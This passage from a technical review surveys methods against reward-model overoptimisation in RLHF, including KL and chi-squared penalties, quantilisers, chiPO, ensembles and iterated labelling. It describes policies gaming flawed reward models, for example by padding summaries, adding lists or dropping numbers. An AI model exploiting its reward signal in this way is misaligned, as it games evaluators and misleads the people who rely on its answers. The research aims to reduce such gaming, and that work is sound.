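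Later experiments are compatible with the result but don't test it directly. Laidlaw and colleagues also used a larger reward model as the gold evaluator and a smaller one as the proxy. Without a penalty, gold reward ended at 9.16, far below the reference policy's 16.37. With the best KL penalty, it ended at 16.81. The penalty can therefore prevent a large decline, but stopping the unpenalised run early might have worked just as well. A direct test would compare the two methods at the same KL divergence. The decline that Rafailov and colleagues found in DPO runs occurred despite the KL penalty built into DPO's loss.

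### Why KL divergence is a loose guard

KL divergence is the average of log w over the policy's outputs, where w is how many times likelier an output is under the policy than under the reference policy. Because the logarithm grows slowly, making a very rare output common raises the divergence only a little more than making a fairly rare one common.

Suppose a policy raises one output's probability to 1% and scales down all the others equally. The table shows the resulting KL and χ² divergences from the reference policy. The χ² divergence is the average of (w − 1)² under the reference policy, where w is an output's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy.

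| Reference probability of the output | Times likelier | KL (nats) | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 10 | 0.014 | 0.08 |
| One in a million | 10,000 | 0.08 | 100 |
| One in a billion | 10 million | 0.15 | 100,000 |

With a KL penalty and β at 1, moving 1% of the policy's probability to a one-in-a-billion output adds about 0.15 nats of divergence, so the move is worthwhile if the output's proxy reward exceeds the average by more than about 15. The reward model has almost certainly never been trained on such an output, and the KL penalty makes little allowance for that. The heavy-tail theorem of Kwa and colleagues describes the extreme case of this weakness. Under a χ² penalty, the same move would need a proxy advantage of about ten million to be worthwhile.

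### Capping how much likelier an output can become

A stricter approach is to cap w itself. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduces a method of this kind that Jessica Taylor designed for systems whose goals omit something their operators care about. Its example is a system that tries to make money on the stock market and has no reason to avoid causing a crash.

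Taylor's method, the quantiliser, ranks the reference policy's outputs by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction, in proportion to their reference probabilities. If the fraction is 1/n, each output in it becomes n times likelier and the rest drop to zero. Let h(y) be any harm that is never negative. Then

expected harm under π = Σ π(y)h(y) ≤ n Σ π₀(y)h(y)

so expected harm grows at most n-fold. The proof doesn't depend on what the harm is, how the reward model fails or whether anyone could have foreseen it.

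Best-of-n has the same guarantee. It can select an output only if that output is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times the output's reference probability. In the three-output example, the overrated output C has a reference probability of 1%. Best-of-6 selects it 5.9% of the time, just under the limit of 6%. Best-of-100 selects it 63% of the time, but the limit is then 100%, which is no restriction.

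For a given cap, a quantiliser achieves the highest possible proxy reward, because it raises the probability of the best-scoring outputs to the cap, in order, until no probability is left. An online post, *when to use quantilization*, argues that no other method offers a better trade-off between proxy reward and the limit on harm it can guarantee. A developer who knows only the average harm can't rule out that it is concentrated on the outputs a policy has made most likely relative to the reference. A comment on *explained simply quantilizers* says that best-of-n is almost as good and simpler to run. With normally distributed proxy rewards, picking from the top 1% averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, against 2.51 for best-of-100.

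The guarantee is only useful if the reference policy rarely does harm and n is modest. If one in ten thousand of the reference policy's outputs is harmful, best-of-100 produces such outputs at most 1% of the time, which might be acceptable for bad jokes but not for dangerous medical advice. The developer must also know roughly how often the reference policy causes harm, which is hard to measure when harm is rare. Even with the bound, gold reward can fall, because an n-fold rise in harm can outweigh the improvement in everything else.

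### Penalising χ² divergence

A χ² penalty doesn't set a cap directly, but produces one when rewards are bounded. Maximising average proxy reward minus β/2 times χ² gives

w = 1 + (r − c)/β, or zero where this is negative

where c makes the probabilities sum to one. If rewards lie between 0 and R, no output becomes more than 1 + R/β times likelier. The tilted policy, by contrast, can make an output up to exp(R/β) times likelier. When R/β is 10, the limits are 11 and about 22,000.

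Huang and colleagues added a χ² penalty to DPO by changing one term. Their method, χPO, replaces the log w in DPO's loss with w + log w. The w comes from the χ² penalty, and the log w comes from a KL penalty, which keeps every output's probability above zero. DPO has to work out each output's reward from the policy, and it can't do this if the output's probability is exactly zero, which a pure χ² penalty allows.

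They prove that with a suitable β, χPO's expected gold reward falls short of any other policy's by at most a constant times

V · e^(2R) · √(C · log(N/δ) / M)

Here M is the number of comparisons, N is the number of candidate policies, V limits the range of the implicit rewards, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. C is 1 + χ² for the policy being matched, so it measures how well the data cover that policy. χPO therefore does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. The corresponding guarantees for DPO depend on the candidate policy that the data cover worst.

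The theorem assumes that the comparisons come from the reference policy and follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the language model can implicitly represent the reward behind them. It therefore covers errors due to limited data, but not a reward model that can't represent something people value. The best β also depends on C, which the developer doesn't know, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose β from data. A default β weakens the guarantee, which then scales with C instead of √C. The factor e^(2R), which they attribute to the Bradley–Terry model, is about 22,000 when R is 5, so a developer can't use the theorem to decide how many comparisons to collect.

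An example from the paper illustrates the advantage. Output A has a reward of 0.5 and makes up half of the reference policy's outputs. Outputs B and C are rare, at 0.5% each when there are 100 comparisons; one has a reward of 1 and the other 0. All other outputs have a reward of 0. There is a 13% chance that neither B nor C appears in the data, and then the data can't show which of them has the reward of 1. Suppose the reward model wrongly favours C. The sensible policy is then to give A every time, for a gold reward of 0.5. The table shows the effect of each penalty with this mistaken reward model.

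| β | KL penalty: share of C | KL penalty: gold reward | χPO: share of C | χPO: gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 0.42 | 2% | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 0.20 | 3% | 0.47 |
| 0.05 | over 99% | 0.00 | 5% | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0.00 | 24% | 0.38 |

The reference policy's gold reward is 0.255. With the KL penalty, gold reward has fallen below that by the time β is reduced to 0.1. With χPO, it peaks higher and stays above the starting level throughout the table, so a poorly chosen β does much less harm in this example. Gold reward still declines eventually, and as β approaches zero both methods give C every time.

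The experiments show much the same thing. Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on the Reddit summarisation data and used GPT-4o to judge its summaries against a baseline. The table gives the win rate at the end of training, averaged over three runs.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
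| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting, β = 0.05 and one pass, the difference between χPO and DPO is well within the margin of error. χPO does better when the settings are bad for DPO, but even χPO lost eight points by the fourth pass at β = 0.05. The comparison also somewhat favours χPO, because the same β keeps it much closer to the reference policy. These results are good evidence that χPO tolerates a poor choice of β, but not that it can reach a higher peak than a well-tuned DPO run.

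### A guarantee from correlation alone

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee for χ² that makes no assumption about how the reward model learned its scores. It requires only that proxy and gold reward have a positive correlation, ρ, under the reference policy. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their reference averages. The proxy can then be split into two parts:

proxy = ρ · gold + √(1 − ρ²) · e

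where e has mean zero and variance 1 under the reference policy and is uncorrelated with gold reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which also gave the earlier limit on the growth of error, the average of e under a new policy is at most √χ². Rearranging gives

gain in gold ≥ (1/ρ) · (gain in proxy − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²))

If the right-hand side is positive, gold reward must have risen. To check this, a developer needs to know ρ, which requires gold scores for a sample of the reference policy's outputs but none for the optimised policy's.

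However, the guaranteed gain is small unless the correlation is high. For best-of-n with a normally distributed proxy and a correlation of 0.9, it peaks at about 0.7 standard deviations near n = 10 and falls to zero just before n = 60. With a correlation of 0.5, it never exceeds about 0.14 standard deviations. Like the earlier limit on error, this guarantee describes the worst case, and gold reward may well keep rising after the guaranteed gain has peaked or reached zero.

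In the RLHF experiments, the χ² penalty improved only slightly on the KL penalty. With each penalty at its best strength, the median gold reward over five runs was 16.94 for χ² and 16.81 for KL, a gap smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. The χ² runs were more consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.07, and did well over a wider range of penalty strengths. Choosing the best strength requires gold scores, so these figures show what each penalty can achieve when a developer already has a way to tune it.

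The kind of drift being penalised made a larger difference in tasks with many steps. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an agent to give insulin in a simulation of diabetes, using a proxy reward that overweighted the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin at each step looks like a small change in behaviour, but over time it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. They therefore also penalised changes in how often the agent encountered each combination of situation and action. With a χ² penalty on these changes, true reward improved from the base policy's −72,600 to −47,600, close to the −43,400 from training on the true reward. Penalising only the choice of action at each step, by KL, gave −73,400. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot's single answer, but they differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools, where a per-step penalty could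 miss similar gradual drift.

### Stopping at a target reward

A developer can stop raising the proxy reward once it reaches the value at which gold reward peaks, instead of limiting the distance from the reference policy. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, call this value the proxy point. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations using two rewards. One measured how similar a reply's wording was to that of a reference reply, and the other used a classifier to check whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. The gold score averaged other automatic measures of text quality and variety. When they optimised either reward alone without a KL penalty, the gold score rose and then fell.

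Ordinary early stopping is difficult with two rewards, because one may pass its proxy point before the other reaches its own. *The Perfect Blend*, a paper on multi-task training, cites this work when it calls a single stopping point impractical. The proxy points also interact. Moskovitz and colleagues fitted a surface to the gold scores as a function of both rewards, and its highest point differed from the pair of proxy points they had found separately. They attribute this to correlation between the rewards.

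Their solution gives each reward an adjustable weight. In one version, the policy is trained to stay close to the reference policy while bringing each reward to its target. A reward's weight rises while the reward is below its target and falls while it is above, and can turn negative to push the reward back down. Another version sets a reward's weight to zero once the reward reaches its target. This makes training simpler, but the reward can then drift past its proxy point as the policy continues to improve on the others.

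This approach depends on knowing the proxy points, and finding them requires gold scores throughout training runs that continue past the peak. To reduce this work, Moskovitz and colleagues also developed a method that searches for the points during a single run, using occasional gold scores to choose the next targets. Their experiments used a small model and automatic measures, so it remains unclear how well the approach works with preference models and human judgement. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapted constrained training to a single reward model based on a language model, but it too located the proxy point by training without a KL penalty and checking the results against a gold model.

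### How precisely a developer must know the turning point

The simplest method is to evaluate the policy periodically and keep the version that scores best. Moskovitz and colleagues call it simple but expensive to do this with fresh human ratings. A held-out reward model costs less, but errors it shares with the proxy can delay stopping, as they can with HedgeTune. Noise can also cause a chance dip that looks like the start of the decline.

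Fortunately, the estimate doesn't have to be exact. In Gao and colleagues' formulas, the share of the peak gain that a policy achieves depends only on its KL divergence relative to the turning point, whatever the coefficients:

| KL relative to the turning point | Best-of-n: share of peak gain | Reinforcement learning: share of peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| One half | 91% | 95% |
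| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| Double | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |

Where the formulas hold, stopping at half the optimal divergence loses less true reward than stopping at double, so a developer who is unsure of the optimum should stop early.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the turning point changed with the size of the reward model but hardly at all with the size of the policy. A stopping point might therefore carry over to a larger policy, but not to a new reward model. In the earlier illustration, a better reward model moved the peak from 20 to 106 nats. A developer who switched to the better model but still stopped at 20 nats would get 80% of the new peak gain. One who applied the better model's limit of 106 nats to the worse model would get only 38% of the worse model's peak gain.

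## Improving the reward signal

Limiting the policy's drift keeps it away from some of the reward model's errors but doesn't correct any of them. If a repair to the reward itself removes the errors that cause the decline, gold reward should peak later or higher than before, which stopping early can't achieve. Larger reward models and more comparisons have this effect, but they reduce many kinds of error at once, so it's hard to tell which kind causes the decline. Repairs that target fewer kinds of error are better for testing this.

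### Combining several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that all score the same outputs. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues tested three rules for turning the scores into one reward:

- Mean: the average of the scores.
- Worst case: the lowest score.
- Variance-penalised: the average minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the cost of disagreement.

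The table applies the rules to three invented answers, with λ at 0.5.

| Answer | Three models' scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Bad, overrated by one model | 3.0, 0.6, 0.3 | 1.30 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Bad, overrated by all three | 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 2.00 |

One large error can distort the mean of the three models' scores. The other two rules filter out an answer that only one model overrates, but none of the rules filters out an answer that all three models overrate.

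The last two rules also need scores with a common zero point, which Bradley–Terry training doesn't provide. Different zero points can change which model gives the lowest score and how large the variance looks, though they don't change which answer has the highest mean. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) dealt with this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

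Disagreement between reward models is a sign of poor coverage because they all fit the same comparisons. The data constrain their scores on familiar outputs, but elsewhere the scores depend more on accidents of training. In the earlier example about answer length, suppose that several reward models learn slopes between 0.45 and 0.55 per hundred words. Their predictions for the advantage of a 200-word answer over a 100-word one differ by at most 0.1. For a 600-word answer, they differ by up to 0.5. But even the lowest prediction is an advantage of 2.25, when the 600-word answer is actually worse by 0.83. The models are all wrongly linear in length and differ only in slope, so their disagreement badly understates their error.

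### Five models with the same pretraining

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. They trained five proxies on the same comparisons, changing only the random starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data. In a second set of experiments, they mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons because human annotators disagree at about that rate.

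With 44-million-parameter proxy reward models and best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500, ensembles ended with up to about 30% more gold reward than single reward models when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% more when they were noisy. With clean labels, gold reward did not decline under any of the three rules for combining the models' scores. With noisy labels, it declined only under the mean. The noisy labels probably made individual models' errors too large for averaging five models to offset.

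With PPO and no KL penalty, the worst-case and variance-penalised rules reduced the decline in gold reward but did not prevent it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented the decline with no notable loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent it, and the policy then gained much less gold reward.

During PPO with noisy labels, the variance between the reward models' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimised their mean, but only by about 20% when the objective also penalised variance. The 2.5-fold growth fits the coverage explanation, but selection on noise would also produce it, because an output that one model overrates raises both the mean and the variance.

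### Why pretraining seeds matter

Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, asked how much of a reward model's error an ensemble of this kind can reveal. They pretrained Google's T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, using different random seeds to vary the starting parameters and the sample of text. For each task, they then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times, which gave 25 reward models per size. One task was the Reddit summarisation problem that Stiennon and colleagues studied, with human comparisons.

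The 25 reward models of a given size were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but they differed much more on the outputs that best-of-n selected. When a 3-billion-parameter model chose the best of 64 summaries, it gave its choices an average score of 2.88. Other models from the same pretraining run gave them 2.63, and models from other runs gave them 2.35. Comparing a model with others from its own pretraining run therefore revealed less than half of the overrating revealed by comparing it with models from other runs. At the two smaller sizes, it revealed less than a third.

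A likely reason is that fine-tuning adjusts features the model already has. Two reward models with the same pretraining start from the same features and tend to extrapolate from them in similar ways, even if the fine-tuning data comes in a different order.

If errors specific to one pretraining run contribute to the decline, an ensemble whose members come from different pretraining runs should delay the turning point more than an ensemble whose members share one. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this using PPO with several strengths of KL penalty. The table shows gold reward for the Reddit summaries, as scored by a larger T5 reward model. Each ensemble averages the scores of five members, and the zero point of the gold reward is arbitrary.

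| Reward | 220M proxy: penalty 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 770M proxy: penalty 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | −0.40 | −0.46 | −1.78 | 0.76 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
| Ensemble, same pretraining | −0.39 | −0.46 | −1.31 | 0.78 | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| Ensemble, different pretraining | −0.37 | −0.34 | −0.82 | 0.86 | 1.85 | 2.04 |

With the smallest proxies, varying the pretraining across the ensemble lowered the penalty that gave the highest gold reward from 0.1 to 0.03, but gold reward still fell when the penalty was reduced to 0.01. With the 770-million-parameter proxies, the ensemble with varied pretraining showed no decline in gold reward within the tested range. The ensemble with shared pretraining increased gold reward but did not prevent the decline.

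The larger T5 evaluator had learned from the same comparisons as the proxies, so it may have missed some errors it shared with them. The team therefore also had PaLM 2, a general-purpose Google model that had not seen those comparisons, judge the outputs for the 3-billion-parameter proxies. PaLM 2 also favoured ensembles, but its judgements showed more cases in which quality fell as the KL divergence grew, so the T5 evaluator had overstated how well ensembles worked.

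### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues identified five behaviours that policies learned when trained against either an ensemble of reward models with varied pretraining or one of its members. On a dialogue task, the share of answers containing lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the comparison data. Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the passages they copied from the post. On a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, news summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

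Ensembles brought only small improvements on the factual consistency task, and varying the pretraining made little difference. The team suspects that every reward model there favoured short summaries, since these have fewer chances to be wrong. When all the models make the same error, no method of combining their scores can correct it.

Ensembles that save compute by sharing a network raise a similar concern. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) replaced three separate reward models with one network that had three scoring layers. Under PPO, with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, the two designs reached similar gold reward. But the scoring layers all use the same features, so comparing their scores can't reveal an error in those features. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles resisted reward hacking better when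 their members also had small adjustments inside the network than when they differed only in the scoring layer.

### Penalising unfamiliarity with one reward model

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest looking for measures of uncertainty that account for distance from the training data. Yu and colleagues' familiarity penalty, which is based on a small network's prediction errors, is one such measure. In principle, it can mark down an answer that every member of an ensemble would overrate. Methods that use a lower estimate when the reward is uncertain are called pessimistic.

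Yu and colleagues also varied the weight on familiarity, and the table gives the resulting accuracy on GSM8K. A weight of 0 uses only the reward model, and a weight of 1 uses only familiarity.

| Weight on familiarity | Peak accuracy | Accuracy at n = 512 | Decline, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.9% | 71.2% | 7.7 |
| 0.2 | 79.5% | 72.5% | 7.0 |
| 0.4 | 80.3% | 76.0% | 4.3 |
| 0.6 | 81.5% | 80.2% | 1.3 |
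| 0.8 | 82.1% | 81.0% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 81.3% | 79.8% | 1.5 |

The penalty raises the peak as well as reducing the decline, so it does more than early stopping would. But the best mixture scores only about one point higher than familiarity alone, so the results don't rule out the other explanation, that familiarity itself predicts correctness.

The headline figures also overstate the gain. Yu and colleagues report a 15.5% improvement over the reward model's final accuracy, but this compares their method's peak accuracy with the reward model's accuracy at n = 512. When both are measured at n = 512, the relative gain is 13.4%.

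The penalty works best when the small network doesn't predict too well. The more elaborate versions roughly halved the prediction error, but accuracy at n = 512 was 78% to 80%, compared with 81% to 82% for the simpler ones. Yu and colleagues think that a strong network also learns to predict the representations of unfamiliar answers, so its errors no longer distinguish them from familiar ones. A developer therefore can't use prediction error to choose the network and needs some answers of known quality to do so.

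The paper also proves that, when rewards are linear in an answer's features, the penalised choice can beat ordinary best-of-n by an amount that grows at least as fast as √log n. The proof relies on strong assumptions about the features and the reward model, so it doesn't establish that the method will work for a given language model.

### What fresh labels should do

A more direct way to improve coverage is to collect comparisons of the optimised policy's outputs, train a new reward model on them and resume optimisation. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to predict the effect of repeating this process.

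Let the policy move a total distance d, measured as the square root of the KL divergence, in k rounds of equal length. If every round follows the same curve, each one adds

(d/k) · (α − β log(d/k))

Adding up k rounds, and writing log(d/k) as log d − log k, gives

R = d(α − β log d) + βd log k

The first term is the gold reward from a single round over the same distance, and βd log k is the gain from using k rounds instead. With the earlier illustrative values, α = 1 and β = 0.4, the reward from one round peaks at 1.79, at 20 nats. Covering that distance in four rounds would add 2.49, bringing the total to 4.28.

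The prediction depends on two assumptions. The coefficients α and β must stay the same in every round, and the distances must add up, so that four rounds of length d/4 take the policy a distance d from where it started. Gao and colleagues based the second assumption on how KL divergence grew in their runs.

They interpret the coefficients to mean that fresh labels counter the errors on unfamiliar outputs, which β represents, but don't change the losses from selecting on noise, which are part of α. They note that the formula can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds. In the numerical example, if gold rewards are normally distributed with unit variance, it fails beyond 12 rounds because the predicted gain would exceed 1.41d, the limit for any optimiser.

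### Four rounds in practice

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, 70-million-parameter proxy reward models and the same 7-billion-parameter gold model that Coste and colleagues used. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions and the gold model labelled them. A new reward model then learned from the comparisons, and PPO ran for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty. Most results cover eight random seeds.

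The team tested different ways of using earlier comparisons and starting the policy in each round. The best combination trained each reward model on all the comparisons so far and restarted the policy from the original reference policy every time. In the first round, gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence. Gains were small after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained.

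Keeping all the comparisons also quadruples the training set by the fourth round, so the extra data, as well as better coverage, could explain the improvement. Another version controls for this by training each reward model on only the 1,000 newest comparisons. When the policy was restarted each round, this version also did much better in the fourth round than in the first, although not as well as the version that kept everything. Both rounds used the same number of comparisons, and the main difference was which policy had written the answers. This is strong evidence that coverage matters, at least for small reward models with little data.

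Starting each round from the last policy, as Gao and colleagues' formula assumes, worked worst. The policy over-optimised in the first two rounds, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to a loss of variety in the policy's outputs, which leaves PPO with few alternatives to reinforce. Starting partway between the previous starting point and the latest policy gave steady improvement, but the runs that had deteriorated most did not recover.

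This failure doesn't refute the formula, because the rounds were much longer than the formula requires. The formula predicts a benefit from dividing a fixed distance into short stretches and collecting new labels before gold reward has fallen far. Wolf and colleagues ran each round well past the peak in gold reward, so the next round started from a damaged policy. If the policy is restarted each round, distances no longer add up as the formula assumes. The improvement between rounds then comes from better reward models, so the coefficients aren't constant either. A direct test would fix the total distance, vary the number of rounds and continue from each policy before its gold reward peaks.

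Wolf and colleagues also combined the reward models from successive rounds. With 70-million-parameter proxies, the mean of the models' rewards was not significantly better than the newest model alone. With 160-million-parameter proxies, the mean and the worst-case rule came close to the version that kept all the comparisons. This is an unusual ensemble, though, because each model learned from a different policy's outputs, so some disagreement is bound to arise from the older models' outdated training data.

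### Reward models that learn from their own scores

Fresh labels cost money, so some researchers update the reward model during training without any. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) propose one such method, R2M, in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*. Unlike an ordinary reward model, which uses only the text of an answer, R2M also uses the policy's internal representation of it. After each policy update, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt and trains on them as if an annotator had preferred the higher-scoring one. This training changes only the scoring layer and a small added component. Answers to the same prompt become more alike as training goes on, so an extra training term spreads out their scores.

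*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related method, SAVE, which adds a second output to the reward model. This output estimates the average score of the current policy's answers to a prompt. Answers that score above the estimate count as good, and those below it count as bad. SAVE updates the reward model to push the scores of the two groups further apart, then uses the updated model to train the policy. Early in training, it ignores answers that score close to the estimate.

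Both methods expose the reward model to the policy's latest outputs, but neither adds outside information about which outputs are better. In the example with outputs A, B and C, the reward model overrates C. Suppose the policy draws two different outputs and the reward model labels the higher-scoring one as the winner. Under the reference policy, 96% of these labels agree with gold reward, because nearly all pairs consist of A and B. Under the policy tilted at strength 3, only 12% do, because most pairs consist of B and C. Training on these labels would strengthen the error the policy is exploiting. Self-labelling can therefore help while the reward model is mostly right about the policy's outputs, but it is least reliable after the turning point.

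The theory behind R2M has a similar gap. Its theorem bounds the reward model's misalignment by the sum of two terms. R2M can shrink the first, but the second, which appears to represent the shift in the policy's outputs, is the same as for an ordinary reward model.

The reported results are nevertheless positive. With the reinforcement learning method RLOO, R2M raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of answers to user instructions, by 5.2% to 8.0%. After a correction for length, the gain was 2.9% to 6.1%, so longer answers may account for part of the uncorrected gain. R2M also raised the win rate on Reddit summaries by 6.3%. SAVE raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 51.7% to 54.2%, and the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, from 30.2% to 33.9%. SAVE's average accuracy on six benchmarks that test reward models directly rose from 76.0% to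 77.3%.

These evaluators are separate from the proxies. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard normally use general-purpose language models as judges, and the reward-model benchmarks have fixed labels that SAVE can't change. Separate evaluators can still share a proxy's biases, such as favouring a certain style. The benchmark answers also come from other models, so higher accuracy on them doesn't show that SAVE scores its own optimised policy's answers more accurately. Win rates show that the trained policies improved, but finding a turning point requires measuring gold reward repeatedly as optimisation increases.

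### Which causes the repairs support

The main evidence for the poor-coverage explanation comes from the rounds in which Wolf and colleagues replaced the comparisons without increasing their number. The effect of the familiarity penalty also supports this explanation, but it could be explained another way. The self-updating methods don't test coverage cleanly because they add new outputs without reliable labels.

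Averaging reward models tests a different cause, since it removes errors specific to one training run. Its success in best-of-n with clean labels suggests that selection on such errors causes a good part of the decline in gold reward. These errors need not be independent and equal in size, as the simplest theory assumes, and noise of that kind can't make gold reward fall. They may well be largest on unfamiliar outputs, in which case averaging and better coverage correct the same errors in different ways.

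The ensemble results are evidence against heavy tails in the errors of individual models. Suppose that five reward models have independent errors, and that each model's chance of an error above t is t⁻². An error above 100 then has a probability of one in 10,000 for a single model, about one in 50,000 for the mean of the five, and one in 10²⁰ for the worst case, which is the lowest of the five scores. If errors like these caused the decline, the worst-case rule should have done far better than the mean, but it did not for best-of-n with clean labels. Eisenstein and colleagues also found little difference between the rules, and the mean usually did best or nearly so. These results can't rule out a heavy-tailed error that all the models share, and none of the experiments measured the tails directly.

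The limit set by the amount of data is also untested, although the small gains after Wolf and colleagues' third round are consistent with it. In Aouad and colleagues' theory, if one answer in a hundred suits a given prompt, the ceilings for 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 comparisons are 2.47, 2.73, 2.87 and 2.96 standard deviations, so each round of 1,000 would add less than the one before. But the theory assumes that nobody uses the rewards to choose which answers to compare, while later rounds compare answers from a policy that training has already improved.

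None of these repairs can make the reward model capture qualities that the labels leave out. Coste and colleagues, like Wolf and colleagues, took their labels from the same gold model they used to evaluate the result, so their experiments could not include a gap between the labels and what people want. Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons, but assessed the optimised policies only with automatic evaluators.
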